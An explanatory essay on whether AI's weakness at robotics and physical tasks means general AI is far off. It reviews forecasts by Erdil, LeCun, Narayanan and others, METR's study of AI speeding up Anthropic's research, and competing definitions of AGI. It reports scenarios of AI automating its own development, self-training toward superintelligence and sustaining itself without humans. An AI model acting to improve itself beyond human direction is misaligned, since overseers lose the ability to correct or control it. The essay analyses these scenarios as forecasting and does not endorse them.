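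Brooks's robots did show how much a machine could do with hardly any reasoning. One, Herbert, moved around MIT offices collecting empty soda cans from desks. It had no central plan, and the parts of its program didn't send each other messages. One part used a laser to line the robot up with a can. Another started moving the arm when it detected that the wheels had stopped. The hand closed whenever something broke an infrared beam between its fingers, so a person could hand Herbert a can and it would carry on as if it had found one. Brooks's slogan for this approach was "the world is its own best model," meaning that the robot looked again instead of relying on memory.

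Herbert is evidence that a robot can collect cans without symbols, but it doesn't show that reasoning can grow out of such behaviour. Brooks acknowledged that both camps relied on hope. His opponents hoped that sophisticated reasoning in simple settings would extend to messy ones, while he hoped that simple behaviour in messy settings would extend to sophisticated tasks. In *Building Brains for Bodies*, Brooks and Stein (1993) planned to test his hope by building a robot with vision, hearing and hands that would learn to think by building on its bodily experiences, moving on to increasingly abstract tasks. The robot, called Cog, learned to look at things and reach for them but never progressed to abstract thought.

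Language models acquired much of what Brooks expected to come last, including fluent language and expert knowledge, without being able to move around in the physical world. A strict reading of his hypothesis rules this out. A defender can reply that the models get their grounding secondhand from the millions of people who wrote the text, and that this will show on anything the text doesn't cover. Brooks still believes in embodied intelligence, the idea that intelligence comes from interaction with the physical world. Wladawsky-Berger (2026) discusses a recent post in which Brooks traces this idea to Alan Turing.

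#### LeCun's case against language models

Yann LeCun, who shared the 2018 Turing Award and was chief AI scientist at Meta, makes the current version of the argument. He grants that language models are useful. He thinks they handle strings of symbols well and can pass exams but don't understand the physical world, according to *A four-year-old has seen more of the world than ChatGPT*, The Next Web's report from a conference in Paris in July 2026. He starts from the premise that much of human knowledge and thought "has nothing to do with language", as he told the investor Annelies Gamble in *AI for the Real World*. If so, a model that learns only from text can't reach human-level intelligence, however much text there is, because text contains too little of what people know.

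LeCun illustrates this with a comparison from an interview, reported by the Chinese technology site IT之家 in *杨立昆：仅靠文本训练 AI 永远无法达到人类水平智能*. A large language model learns from 20 to 30 trillion tokens, or word fragments, of about three bytes each. That is somewhat under 100 terabytes, nearly all the text publicly available on the internet. A four-year-old has been awake for about 16,000 hours, and the optic nerves carry about 2 megabytes a second. At that rate, the child has taken in about 115 terabytes through the eyes alone, about as much data as the largest models get from text.

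The two totals measure different things. Most of what reaches the eye repeats what it received a moment earlier, whereas text is a condensed record of what people thought worth writing down. People who are blind from birth receive almost none of those 115 terabytes and still learn to reason as well as anyone else. Their case is evidence against the importance of visual data, but it doesn't show whether having a body matters, because they still touch, hear and move. LeCun's comparison also concerns models that learn from text alone, while many developers now train on images and video too.

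LeCun wants to replace language models with world models, systems that predict what will happen next, including the effects of a machine's possible actions. In a talk that Brown University (2026) reported, he explained that a machine with such a model can plan by comparing the predicted results of different actions. He called the idea that language models will reach human-level intelligence "complete BS". His company, AMI Labs, has raised over $1 billion to build world models. Its systems reduce a scene to an abstract summary and predict how the summary will change, instead of predicting every pixel of the next video frame. This lets them ignore details that nobody could predict, such as the movement of each leaf on a tree.

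LeCun repeated the case in Seoul in October 2026, telling the audience that language models don't reliably understand physical laws or predict the consequences of actions (Nam, 2026, *AI pioneer sees Korea's role in developing world model*). He cited robots and self-driving cars as evidence that understanding language is far from understanding the real world.

That evidence shows that the machines that control robots lack something, but not that mathematics, law or programming requires it. The argument also doesn't include a date. If language models are a dead end, general AI will arrive when world models or some other approach succeeds, which could take five years or fifty. LeCun is raising money on the expectation that his approach will work. People who cite him for long timelines need their own estimate of how long the replacement will take.

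### The shrinking speed advantage

In *The case for multi-decade AI timelines*, Erdil (2025) estimated that the full automation of remote work, meaning AI that can do every job task people can do from a computer, was about 20 years away. This milestone doesn't require robots, so AI could reach it while plumbers and cooks still had their jobs.

The gap matters to his argument because it affects the cost of running AI. Erdil thinks tasks that brains do badly have created the common impression that once a machine can do a task at all, it soon does it far faster and more cheaply than a person. Computers are perhaps billions of times faster than people at arithmetic, but only about 1,000 times faster at translation. At more independent work, such as the web research that OpenAI's Deep Research tool did in 2025, they were less than ten times faster. The machine's advantage shrinks as tasks get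 closer to what brains evolved to do. He concludes that AI able to do all remote work will at first need at least as much computing power as the brains of the people who do that work now.

A date then depends on when the world will have that much computing power. Erdil assumed that the price of computing will keep falling at its present rate, so that in 20 years a dollar will buy 3 × 10<sup>20</sup> operations. If the world then spends $10 trillion a year on data centres, it can buy 3 × 10<sup>33</sup> operations a year, or about 10<sup>26</sup> FLOP/s (floating-point operations per second). He put a human brain at 10<sup>15</sup> FLOP/s, so the data centres would have roughly ten times the computing power of 8 billion brains, which is 8 × 10<sup>24</sup> FLOP/s. At the end of 2024, all of Nvidia's data-centre chips together had about 4 × 10<sup>21</sup> FLOP/s, the equivalent of 4 million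 brains.

This calculation shows that computing power could be well past the threshold by 2045, but it doesn't show when the crossing will happen, which may be much sooner. The sources for 80,000 Hours' *What the hell happened with AGI timelines in 2026?* include an Epoch AI finding that global AI computing capacity is doubling every seven months. Growing from 4 × 10<sup>21</sup> to 8 × 10<sup>24</sup> takes about 11 doublings, so at that rate the machines would overtake all human brains in about 2031. Capacity can't grow this fast for long, because most of the growth comes from companies spending more each year, but growth would have to slow a great deal to delay the crossing until the 2040s.

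Erdil also set the threshold higher than his premise requires. He argued that AI needs as much computing power as the people who do remote work, but he compared it with the whole world's population. If a tenth of that population does such work, the threshold falls tenfold. But the top of his 2024 range for a single brain, 10<sup>16</sup>, would raise it tenfold. The calculation is a plausibility check, with an error of at least a factor of ten in either direction.

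He also noted that AI companies were earning only about $10,000 a year for each H100 or equivalent chip, close to the world's average output per person, and that the figure hadn't grown since the release of ChatGPT. He took this as a sign that AI wasn't yet far more productive than people for the computing power it used. But $10,000 a year is little more than a dollar an hour, near what it costs to rent such a chip. Competition tends to keep revenue per chip near that cost, even if the chip's work is worth far more to the customer.

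### A forecast from revenue

The 20-year median is based mainly on AI revenue. Erdil argued that no benchmark measures how close AI is to doing all remote work, whereas revenue at least shows what customers will pay for. Workers receive about 60 per cent of US national income, and jobs that people could do from home account for 46 per cent of wages, so those jobs pay about $7.4 trillion a year. He multiplied this by four because the US economy is about a quarter of the world's, then reduced the result to $20 trillion because other countries have fewer such jobs. On this reasoning, AI will be doing this work when its revenue reaches $20 trillion a year.

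Erdil then projected Nvidia's revenue, which includes sales to most buyers of AI chips. At its average growth rate, it would reach $20 trillion in seven or eight years. But since early 2023 it had been adding a steady $20 billion or so to its annual rate each quarter, and at that pace reaching $20 trillion would take centuries. Erdil chose a path in between, on which the growth rate falls by about 30 per cent each time revenue doubles. His precedent was the revenue of internet companies, which doubled every year in the 1990s, from under $1 billion to $800 billion, but has since doubled at most twice after adjusting for inflation.

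The size of the slowdown matters, although Erdil wrote that the exact 30 per cent didn't, because any slowdown would put full automation decades away. Nvidia's revenue in early 2025 was running at roughly $150 billion a year, about seven doublings short of $20 trillion. If the first doubling takes a year, the total time depends on the slowdown as follows.

| Fall in growth rate with each doubling | Years for seven doublings |
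|---|---|
| none | 7 |
| 10 per cent | about 10 |
| 20 per cent | about 15 |
| 30 per cent, as Erdil assumed | about 26 |
| 50 per cent, which is straight-line growth | 127 |

If progress slows mildly, general AI would arrive in ten or fifteen years. Erdil allowed for this, giving about a 30 per cent chance of full automation within ten years.

Other forecasters replied that the more obvious revenue to extrapolate was AI companies' own sales, which were then about $20 billion a year and tripling annually. If those companies keep a tenth of the $20 trillion that their systems are worth, they would reach the threshold when their sales hit $2 trillion, which would take a little over four years at that rate.

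Nvidia's revenue has so far not slowed as Erdil expected. *Nvidia doubled its quarterly revenue to $96 billion and crushes estimates* (Fortune, 2026) reported growth of 106 per cent over the year to July 2026. Nvidia was adding about $50 billion to its annual rate each quarter, two and a half times the straight-line pace. If revenue kept doubling that quickly, it would reach $20 trillion around the start of 2032, about when Erdil's steepest projection had it. His own rule, restarted from July 2026, gives about fifteen years, or 2041. One more year of fast growth therefore moves his forecast a few years earlier but does not refute it, because he predicted a slowdown over many doublings and there has been time for only one or two.

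AI companies' sales have been the bigger surprise. In November 2023, Erdil expected leading AI companies to take about ten years to reach annual revenue of $30 billion to $100 billion. According to *Anthropic revenue run rate tops $65 billion, source says* (Reuters, 2026), Anthropic's annualized revenue had passed $65 billion by the end of July 2026. Tamay Besiroglu, who founded Mechanize with Erdil, a company that aims to automate all work, set a higher threshold in a 2025 interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel. He said he wouldn't change his mind much if OpenAI reached $100 billion a year, but would change it considerably at $500 billion, which no AI developer is near yet.

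### Faster workers and faster research

Critics also object that Erdil treats AI workers as replacements for ordinary people, working at human speed. Companies can already pay extra to run a model more than ten times faster. Even before AI can do every remote job, they could use the fastest and most capable systems for the few jobs where speed matters most, such as AI research, and those systems would then help automate everything else.

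Erdil thinks a software-only singularity, a runaway speed-up in which AI improves AI software without matching growth in hardware, is unlikely. Research jobs involve much more than writing code and interpreting results, so he doesn't expect AI to master them long before other remote work. Researchers also need computers to run experiments on and data to learn from, and a million AI researchers would soon run short of both. Many of the best software improvements work only at large scale, so progress in software may stall if hardware stops growing. He does expect explosive economic growth eventually, but only after AI has automated much of the economy and can expand chip production along with everything else.

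He called these arguments "not very strong" and thought that if they failed, a singularity was about as likely as not. He gave about a 10 per cent chance that, within a decade, AI software would improve ten times as fast for at least a few months while the stock of computing power no more than doubled. Together, these estimates imply that he gave his arguments about an 80 per cent chance of holding.

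In 2026, forecasters who give more weight to automated research have moved their dates earlier. AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* forecasts when an AI company would rather lay off all its human software engineers than stop using AI to write software. Daniel Kokotajlo, one of its forecasters, moved his median from late 2029 to mid-2028. The group's later *Q2.5 2026 timelines update* shortened its timelines slightly further. Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks* raised the estimated chance of fully automated AI research by the end of 2028 from about 15 per cent to a little under 30, in large part because AIs had succeeded at big software tasks whose results are easy to check. Erdil could accept all of this evidence and still doubt that research as a whole will follow, because it is much harder to check whether someone has chosen the right experiment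 to run.

His own forecasts have moved earlier too. His median estimate for AI that can do any remote job was 40 years away in November 2023, about 30 in the Epoch AI podcast and about 20 in the April 2025 article. He attributed the first of these changes largely to revenue growing faster than he had expected. In the interview with Patel he gave the date as around 2045. He doesn't seem to have published a new forecast since. FutureSearch's *How long until AI automates all cognitive labor?*, which tracks him among other forecasters, found that everyone who revised a forecast between January and April 2026 moved it earlier.

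## The view that the gap says little about general AI

The forecasters who shortened their timelines in 2026 cited AI's progress in software engineering and research, not better robots. Kokotajlo and others expect AI to automate its own development before it solves robotics, so they think clumsy robots make general AI look further off than it is. Narayanan also rejects the gap as a measure, but he thinks AI is worse at reasoning than Moravec's paradox implies, and that people who believe the paradox expect superhuman reasoning too soon.

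### Four kinds of task

Narayanan's main complaint, in his January 2026 essay for AI as Normal Technology, is that nobody has tested the paradox. Testing it would mean scoring a sample of tasks on how hard each one is for people and for AI, then plotting one score against the other. If the paradox were a general rule, the points would slope downwards. The hard part is choosing which tasks to sample. Narayanan sorts tasks into four cells, shown here with his examples.

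| | Easy for AI | Hard for AI |
|---|---|---|
| **Easy for people** | judging how bright an image is; tic-tac-toe | playing soccer; folding clothes |
| **Hard for people** | searching the web; chess | spotting hit songs; predicting stock prices; reading undeciphered scripts |

AI researchers mostly discuss the two cells in which a task is easy for people or machines but not both. Soccer interests them as a test of progress because people can play it and machines can't yet. Web search interests them because it saves people so much work that companies keep paying to improve it. Tasks that are easy for both get little attention, though programmers solve thousands of them every day. Tasks that are hard for both see almost no progress. Narayanan also puts NP-complete problems, which include many scheduling and routing puzzles, in this last cell. Mathematicians have strong reasons to think that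 no fast method solves every case of these problems, so researchers work on approximate versions instead.

The example below uses invented tasks and scores to show the effect of ignoring two cells. Scores range from 1 (trivial) to 10 (impossible at present).

| Invented example | Difficulty for people | Difficulty for AI |
|---|---|---|
| Say which of two photos is brighter | 1 | 2 |
| Play tic-tac-toe | 2 | 1 |
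| Fold a basket of laundry | 2 | 9 |
| Open an unfamiliar door | 1 | 8 |
| Multiply ten-digit numbers | 8 | 1 |
| Play chess at master level | 9 | 2 |
| Predict next month's share prices | 9 | 8 |
| Read an undeciphered script | 8 | 9 |

A correlation runs from −1, where one score falls steadily as the other rises, to +1, where they rise together. Across all eight tasks, the correlation between how hard people find a task and how hard AI finds it is exactly zero, so the first doesn't help to predict the second. Researchers tend to leave out the first two tasks and the last two. The correlation is −0.96 among the four tasks they keep and +0.96 among the four they leave out.

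Invented scores can't show whether the correlation across real tasks is positive or negative. This would be hard to learn from a large survey too, because there is no agreed list of all tasks to sample from, and the surveyor could get almost any correlation by sampling more tasks from some cells than from others. Narayanan is right that there is no evidence for the general rule, but for the same reason nobody has shown that the true correlation is zero.

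The scores are also open to argument. A reader commenting on the essay at AI as Normal Technology objected that soccer is hard for most people to learn, while web search is merely boring and slow. "Hard" can mean that a task requires long practice, takes a long time, or is unpleasant, and a task may change cells depending on the meaning chosen.

### What survives for perception and movement

The selection effect defeats Pinker's version of the paradox, which covers all tasks. It also undermines attempts to predict how well AI will do at an untried task from how hard people find it. Moravec's narrower claim, which compared perception and mobility with intelligence tests and checkers, doesn't depend on a correlation across all possible tasks.

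Another of Narayanan's readers defended the paradox in this narrower form, as a contrast between physical reality and abstractions. A chess position fits into 32 bytes, while exabytes of data (billions of gigabytes) would not fully describe a flower. A robot picking the flower needs only a tiny part of that description, but it has to work out which part.

The choice of examples for each group can still bias the comparison. Judging the brightness of an image is a perceptual task, and Narayanan puts it among the easiest tasks. Automatic doors detect people, and factory robots weld car bodies. Someone who compared these tasks with NP-complete problems would conclude that perception and movement are easier for machines.

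One can avoid picking convenient examples by choosing tasks without regard to how well machines have done at them. Moravec chose his two groups of tasks after seeing the results, but a one-year-old can do so few things that he had little room to be selective. Machines took decades longer to do most of those things than to play checkers.

The early laboratories provide better evidence, because researchers there picked their problems before anyone knew how hard they were. Papert's summer vision project and Minsky's block-building robot both proved harder than expected. These are only a few cases, but Narayanan's selection effect can't explain them, so the narrower claim is historically accurate.

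The gap is a weaker basis for prediction, since some of its causes were unrelated to how hard the tasks are. The Atlantic's *AI Is Running Circles Around Robotics* (2023) reported that fewer people worked on robotics than on AI, that investors expected low returns, and that robot companies kept what they learned to themselves. A failed experiment could also destroy thousands of dollars' worth of hardware, and there is little recorded data on how people's muscles and joints move. More money can fix much of this. To the extent that robots lagged because few people worked on them, the gap reflects past investment as well as difficulty.

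### Reasoning that is hard to check

Narayanan also argues that reasoning isn't easy for AI. Moravec had in mind programs such as STRIPS, a 1970s planning system that could work out how to stack blocks in a closed domain, where the programmer can state all the rules in advance. Such programs quickly went wrong on real-world problems. IBM's Watson likewise excelled in narrow demonstrations but failed in settings that differed from its training. Open-ended reasoning takes common sense, which believers in Moravec's paradox themselves list among the things that are hard for machines. Narayanan concludes that AI still can't replace human expertise in open-ended fields such as law and scientific research.

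Narayanan offers several possible reasons. A chess program can play millions of games and learn the result of each immediately, but nobody can instantly tell an AI which of a million legal arguments are good. In medicine, an AI's reasoning can't make up for what nobody has yet discovered about the body. He also speculates that abstract reasoning depends on what animal brains learned over hundreds of millions of years, rather than being a separate skill. This is close to Brooks's view, though Narayanan doesn't argue that AI needs a body.

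Narayanan thinks the paradox does harm in two ways. People who regard reasoning as a single skill see AI win at chess and expect it to run companies or governments soon. Some are alarmed enough to favour extreme policies, such as funding AI science at the expense of human scientists. People also take false comfort from the idea that robotics is a hard problem and can't improve overnight. Computer vision was once a standard example of a hard problem, until its breakthrough around 2012. He gives no date for general AI. He would rather people prepared for technology that is clearly coming, because even breakthroughs spread slowly. Factories, for example, took 40 years to replace steam power with electricity.

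#### Mathematics and research in 2026

AI has become much better at mathematics since he wrote. Telling the Future's *Is This the Singularity?* reports that OpenAI announced one of its internal models had solved the Navier–Stokes existence and smoothness problem. This problem, one of the most famous in mathematics, is to determine whether the equations for fluid flow always have well-behaved solutions.

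Mathematics isn't narrow in the way chess is, because a mathematician can try endless steps, and choosing the promising ones used to take years of training. Narayanan could still answer that it is a closed domain, since the rules of proof are fixed and other people or programs can check the result. If OpenAI's proof holds up, AI can reason better than experts across a very large field, provided someone can check the answer. That would fit Narayanan's point about feedback but count against his broader suspicion that superhuman reasoning is a myth.

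The evidence on research is more favourable to Narayanan. R&D World's *AI agents with $3,000 budget flunk open-ended AI research assignment* describes a test in which agents running on Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 had six days to investigate the central questions of two unpublished AI papers. The agents read the literature, ran hundreds of experiments and wrote up the results without help. The scientists who had written the original papers then graded the work as conference reviewers and rejected both attempts, giving one 2 out of 6 and the other 1. The agents had trouble deciding which hypothesis was worth a week of computing and noticing when an approach had failed. One declared its project finished seven hours before the deadline, and neither spent half its budget. The test covered only two papers, and the graders already had their own answers to the questions, but the agents failed at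 the kind of judgment that Narayanan says AI lacks.

Some of that judgment may be improving. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) cites Anthropic's comparison of its models with human researchers at making AI research decisions. Claude models released in 2025 made better decisions than the researchers half the time, and Claude Mythos Preview did so 64 per cent of the time in April 2026. Anthropic was testing its own product, and making one good decision is easier than steering a project for six days. Still, Narayanan's claim now looks strongest for long projects in which the researcher has to judge whether the work is good.

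### Robots last, but soon afterwards

The second camp largely agrees with Moravec about the order in which AI will master skills, with work on a computer first and physical work last. But its members don't think a wide gap means general AI is far off. AI research is itself done on a computer, so they expect AI to master it before physical work, and progress to speed up once it does.

The argument starts with AI taking over more of AI research, from writing code to choosing experiments. Each model speeds up the development of the next, until AI is better than people at nearly all mental work. AI can then direct people's physical work. Forethought's *The Industrial Explosion* predicts that this will happen before fully autonomous robot factories appear, because giving instructions requires only mental ability. People can work only so efficiently, so demand for more physical labour leads to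 investment in robots that replace them. On this account, robots could still be much worse than people at housework only a few years before they become better at it.

Kokotajlo described this sequence in an interview summarised by the Turkish newspaper Sözcü in *Her şeyini riske atıp uyardı*. He expects companies to automate coding and AI research first, and models that train themselves without human help to reach superintelligence soon after. He defines superintelligence as AI that is smarter, faster and cheaper than people in every field, and gives it about a 50 per cent chance of arriving by 2029. He thinks that, technically, no job is safe. In *One of AI’s most careful thinkers finally sounds the alarm*, Paul Christiano (2026), an AI researcher on the board of the OpenAI Foundation, also expects much faster progress within a year or two, as AI begins to automate AI research the way it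 has already automated mathematics. He thinks this could soon lead to billions of AI agents that are better than the best people at almost everything.

The boldest version of this view does not rely on the speed-up. AI Frontiers' *AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion* assumes no new technologies and no self-improvement to superintelligence. It argues that AI capable of mental work could also do physical work, because building the machinery would be relatively straightforward. Anyone who thinks the gap matters will dispute that last claim, on the grounds that hard problems have held robots back.

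If this view is right, robots' poor performance is no evidence that general AI is far off. But the view is hard to test against progress in robotics, because it is consistent with both slow and fast progress. The view would be hard to defend if AI took over most AI research and robots still hardly improved for many years.

### How strong the feedback loop is

The second camp's dates depend on how much a better model speeds up the search for the next one. Erdil doubts that this effect can keep progress accelerating without more hardware. In a model by Cunningham and colleagues, AI progress keeps accelerating even if the number of human researchers and the amount of computing power stop growing, provided that three quantities multiply to more than 1.

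- The return to research is how fast algorithms improve for a given growth in research effort. Both have roughly tripled each year, so the ratio is about 1.
- The response of capability to algorithms is about 6.5. On the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one score, a model gains about 6.5 points when its algorithms become 2.7 times as efficient.
- The response of research to capability is how much more research gets done for each extra point on the index. This is the number nobody has measured well.

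The product exceeds 1 only if the last quantity is more than 1 divided by 6.5, or about 15 per cent per point. Claude Opus 4.8 scores one point more than its predecessor, Opus 4.7, so switching to it would have had to make Anthropic's research about 15 per cent more productive.

To estimate the actual figure, Cunningham and colleagues started with Claude 3.7 Sonnet, released in February 2025, when studies had not clearly shown that AI helped engineers at all. Opus 4.8 scores 16 points higher than that model. In a survey about Claude Mythos Preview, Anthropic's staff said that AI made them four times as productive. A fourfold gain over 16 points is about 9 per cent a point, so the loop is a little over half as strong as it would need to be to sustain itself. Cunningham and colleagues therefore judge that it can't yet do so, though it seems to be getting stronger.

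This verdict depends on uncertain estimates that could make the loop look weaker or stronger. They think fourfold is very likely an overestimate, and faster staff speed up only part of the work. If salaries are a third of research costs, as one estimate they cite suggests, 9 per cent becomes about 3. But they also list a newer estimate that algorithms improve tenfold a year instead of threefold. In their formula, that lowers the threshold to about 7 per cent, so the loop would already be strong enough. In a note for METR (2026), two of them called the calibration "very loose" and said they couldn't rule out a long and rapid acceleration. The futurist Ramez Naam, in *Where’s the “intelligence explosion”?*, is more sceptical and thinks the loop would have to be five to ten times stronger to sustain itself.

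#### METR's study of Anthropic

More direct evidence came in November 2026, after METR spent 11 weeks examining Anthropic's internal data. Its researchers found that the benchmark scores of Anthropic's models had grown 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (95 per cent confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8), according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*. They were confident that faster growth in training compute wasn't the cause. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports that they attributed about 80 per cent of the current speed-up to the use of AI, but stressed that this number was very uncertain. Staff mostly used AI as an assistant rather than to replace researchers.

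The speed-up is probably real, but its size is doubtful. Lorica (2026) points out in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* that METR's estimate ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 depending on how one analyses the benchmarks, and falls to 1.4 when models from other laboratories are included. The earlier rate may also have been unusually low. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) acknowledges that Anthropic removed most of the evidence its assessors found most informative, so outsiders can't check the 80 per cent. Hyperdimensional's *Iron Makes Iron* reports another objection, that Anthropic's spending on computing power is growing even faster than its models' abilities. Ruling out training compute doesn't fully answer this, since laboratories use much of their computing power for experiments.

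Progress can also speed up without any feedback loop. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) found strong evidence of acceleration on three of four measures and attributed it to reasoning models, which people designed to work through a problem at length before answering.

Even if AI doubled the pace, the loop might not sustain itself. Anthropic was also adding staff and computers, and Cunningham and colleagues ask what would happen if it stopped adding them. More worryingly, the effect may be growing. Anthropic's staff said that the best internal model made them about 12 times as productive, twice what they had said a few months earlier about an older model, Claude Mythos 5. If those answers were accurate and applied to research as a whole, the loop would pass the 15 per cent threshold as long as the newer model scored less than about 4.5 points higher than Mythos 5. METR treats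 the answers as very weak evidence, because staff gave them casually in chat polls and because a speed-up for one person isn't the same as a speed-up for the company.

#### Why the loop might stall or miss robots

AI agents may be taking the easy gains first. Cunningham and Shetty (2026), in *An Apple-Picking Model of AI R&D*, compare them to a robot that helps pick apples but reaches only the low-hanging ones. Gains are also limited when AI speeds up only part of a job. If training a model takes two stages of 50 days each and AI can shorten only the first, the total never falls below 50 days. Cunningham and colleagues expect "growth spurts" that end when the part AI can't improve takes up most of the time.

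For robots, the distinction Cunningham and colleagues draw between narrow and broad abilities matters most. The loop needs only the narrow ability to improve AI algorithms, and those improvements are fairly easy to check by running the new code. AI could therefore get rapidly better at programming, mathematics and its own design while progress in messier work stays slow. Narayanan makes a similar point about feedback. Nearly all the evidence of acceleration so far, including METR's index, comes from tasks with clear answers, unlike folding a stranger's laundry. Cunningham and colleagues acknowledge that gains may spill over, for example if narrow AI discovers a way for models to learn from far fewer examples. Robots have so little data that they would benefit greatly from such a method.

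### The steps that need the physical world

AI research and most other mental work can make a lot of progress with computers alone. Directing human workers needs people but no new machines. Most of the physical experiments come at the last step, when AI has to produce robots that can replace those workers.

Hands are a good example. According to Second Thoughts' *15 Reasons Robotics is Hard*, the human hand has about two dozen separate movements and 17,000 touch sensors. Some robot hands match it in one respect, but none match it in all of them, and nobody has made tiny fingertip sensors that survive heavy use. Inference Magazine's *And then we get the robots* describes work on artificial muscles, including a material that contracts when current runs through it but needs a very high voltage. AI can suggest a better material, but somebody then has to make it and test it.

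Intelligence reduces the number of trials needed more than it shortens each one. Suppose a robot's fingertip has to survive ten million grips. At one grip a second, the test takes nearly four months, and testing five designs in turn takes about nineteen months. Engineers can shorten this with harsher tests or by testing many designs at once, so such delays are likely to add months or years, rather than decades, to the development of each difficult part.

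Data may be easier to get than it looks. The four-year-old in LeCun's example has been awake for 16,000 hours, and a thousand robots running for 16 hours a day would record that much in one day. AI would learn less from hours of failed grasping than from hours of skilled work, but in the second camp's sequence, millions of people follow an AI's instructions through cameras and headsets, which could also record how skilled hands move. Companies would have to buy the equipment and persuade people to wear it, which takes time and money however capable the AI is.

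Experts disagree widely about how long all this would take. In *How Long Until AI Doesn’t Need Humans?*, METR's Ajeya Cotra and the journalist Timothy B. Lee debate when AI could sustain itself and grow if every person died. Cotra thinks that point is close, while Lee thinks it may never come. They argue over robots and tacit knowledge, the know-how that people have never written down.

*Understanding and tracking developments in robotics* calls the speed of a robotics take-off a key point of disagreement in AI timelines, but very little work has gone into settling it. In Epoch AI's *The missing half of AI futurism debates*, the writers could think of only one public attempt to work out how much sooner AI labour would deliver a physical technology, Damon Binder's design for a solar power system that robots could build. They knew of none for robot hands.

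## Whether general AI must see, move and handle things

Slow progress on robot hands delays general AI only if the definition of general AI includes manual work. Definitions differ on this, so two people who give different dates for general AI may be predicting different kinds of machine.

### What the definitions require

The most physical of the well-known tests comes from Apple co-founder Steve Wozniak. *Stop treating 'AGI' as the north-star goal of AI research* (2025) recounts that in 2010 he proposed sending a machine into an average American home to find the ingredients and make a cup of coffee. The machine would have to find its way around the house, recognise the coffee and handle the cups, so the test covers all three parts of the gap.

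AI Impacts, a group that surveys AI researchers, sets a broader requirement in its *2022 Expert Survey on Progress in AI*. The survey defines "high-level machine intelligence" as the ability of machines to do every task better and more cheaply than human workers, without human help. Those tasks include plumbing and surgery. AI Impacts told respondents to ignore any advantage that comes simply from being human, as in jury service, and to consider what would be feasible rather than what employers would adopt.

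The forecasting website Metaculus has two questions about general AI, and only one involves a robot. The weaker question first appeared as Metaculus' *When will the first Artificial General Intelligence system be devised*, and Metaculus now calls its subject "weakly general" AI. A single system has to do four things:

- pass as human well enough to win the silver Loebner Prize, an award for conversation programs
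- score 90 per cent on sentences whose ambiguous pronouns take common sense to interpret
- reach the 75th percentile on the mathematics section of the SAT, a US college entrance exam, working from pictures of the pages
- learn the video game *Montezuma's Revenge* from the screen, in the equivalent of less than 100 hours of play

The stronger question is about the "first general AI system". Manifold's *When will the first general AI system be devised*, a copy of the question on a prediction market, gives the criteria in full. The system must pass as human in a two-hour exchange of text, images and sound with judges who try to expose it. It must average 90 per cent on questions from many academic fields, with at least 75 per cent in each, and solve 90 per cent of interview-level programming problems on the first attempt. It must also assemble a 1:8 scale model of a Ferrari racing car at least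 once, given suitable robot hardware and written instructions.

Other definitions deliberately leave out physical work. The Google DeepMind paper *Levels of AGI for Operationalizing Progress on the Path to AGI* (Morris et al., 2023) rates systems by how well they perform and over how wide a range of tasks. It requires general AI to perform mental tasks and what it calls metacognitive ones. *Defining AI Agents* (2026) gives the example of knowing when to ask a person for clarification. *Levels of AGI* says physical ability makes a system more general, but doesn't require it for general AI.

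The definition in the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) covers only occupations that are mainly non-physical. In each one, the system must outperform a professional at the 90th percentile on at least 90 per cent of the useful non-physical tasks, at no more than five times the cost of the human labour.

*A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025) divides intelligence into ten domains, including vision and hearing, each worth 10 per cent. A system that scores 100 per cent counts as general AI. GPT-5, OpenAI's leading model in 2025, scored 57 per cent, including 4 of the 10 points for vision and 6 of the 10 for hearing. Hendrycks and colleagues deliberately left out motor skills and touch.

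*A Definition of AGI* takes its domains from the Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory, a classification of human mental abilities that underlies many intelligence tests. It leaves out touch and movement, although the theory can include them. *A minimal dynamical model of human-AI cognitive coevolution* (2026) cites a version by the psychologist Kevin McGrew, who also co-wrote *A Definition of AGI*. His version has 16 broad abilities, including touch, the sense of one's own movement, and skill in controlling the body. If *A Definition of AGI* had included one more domain for touch and another for movement, all weighted equally, a score of zero on both would have lowered GPT-5's total from 57 to about 48 per cent. The highest possible score for a model without a body would have been about 83 per cent.

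Google DeepMind's later framework, *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues, 2026), lists ten mental faculties. Perception is one of them, but control of a body or robot is only part of another, "generation", which also includes producing text, speech and computer commands.

The table puts the definitions that demand most of the body first.

| Definition | Perception required | Movement required | Median forecast |
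|---|---|---|---|
| Wozniak's coffee test | Finding things in an ordinary home | Moving around the home and handling objects | None |
| AI Impacts, high-level machine intelligence | Whatever any human job needs | Whatever any human job needs | 2047 |
| Metaculus, first general AI system | Images and sound in conversation, and the parts of a model car | Assembling the car once | November 2030 |
| Burnell and colleagues | One of ten faculties, though not every sense | Part of one faculty | None |
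| Morris and colleagues | Whatever mental tasks need | None, though it adds to generality | None |
| Metaculus, weakly general AI | Exam pages and a game screen | None beyond game controls | September 2027 |
| Hendrycks and colleagues | Vision and hearing, 10 per cent each | None beyond moving a pointer on a screen | None |
| Forecasting Research Institute | Whatever non-physical jobs need | None | 2050 |

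### How the definition moves the date

Metaculus forecasters consistently expect a system that must assemble the car to arrive later than one that doesn't have to. In late October 2026, their median dates were November 2030 for the system that must assemble the car and September 2027 for the other, both earlier than in the summer. They gave the car-assembling system a one-in-four chance of arriving by March 2028 and the same chance of arriving after October 2036.

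The difference between the two medians has also changed. The first row below includes the forecast for the weaker question, Anthony's *When will the first weakly general AI system be devised* (2020), cited here by its current title. The second row comes from Metaculus in June.

| Date of forecast | Weakly general AI | First general AI system | Difference in years |
|---|---|---|---|
| October 2025 | October 2027 | June 2033 | 5.7 |
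| June 2026 | June 2028 | February 2033 | 4.6 |
| July 2026 | August 2028 | October 2032 | 4.1 |
| October 2026 | September 2027 | November 2030 | 3.2 |

The questions differ in too many ways besides robotics for the last column to measure the extra time that robotics will take. The stronger question also includes a harder conversation test, the academic questions and the programming problems. A typical college-educated person should find the weaker question's criteria easy, while the stronger question's criteria need only be within reach of some people.

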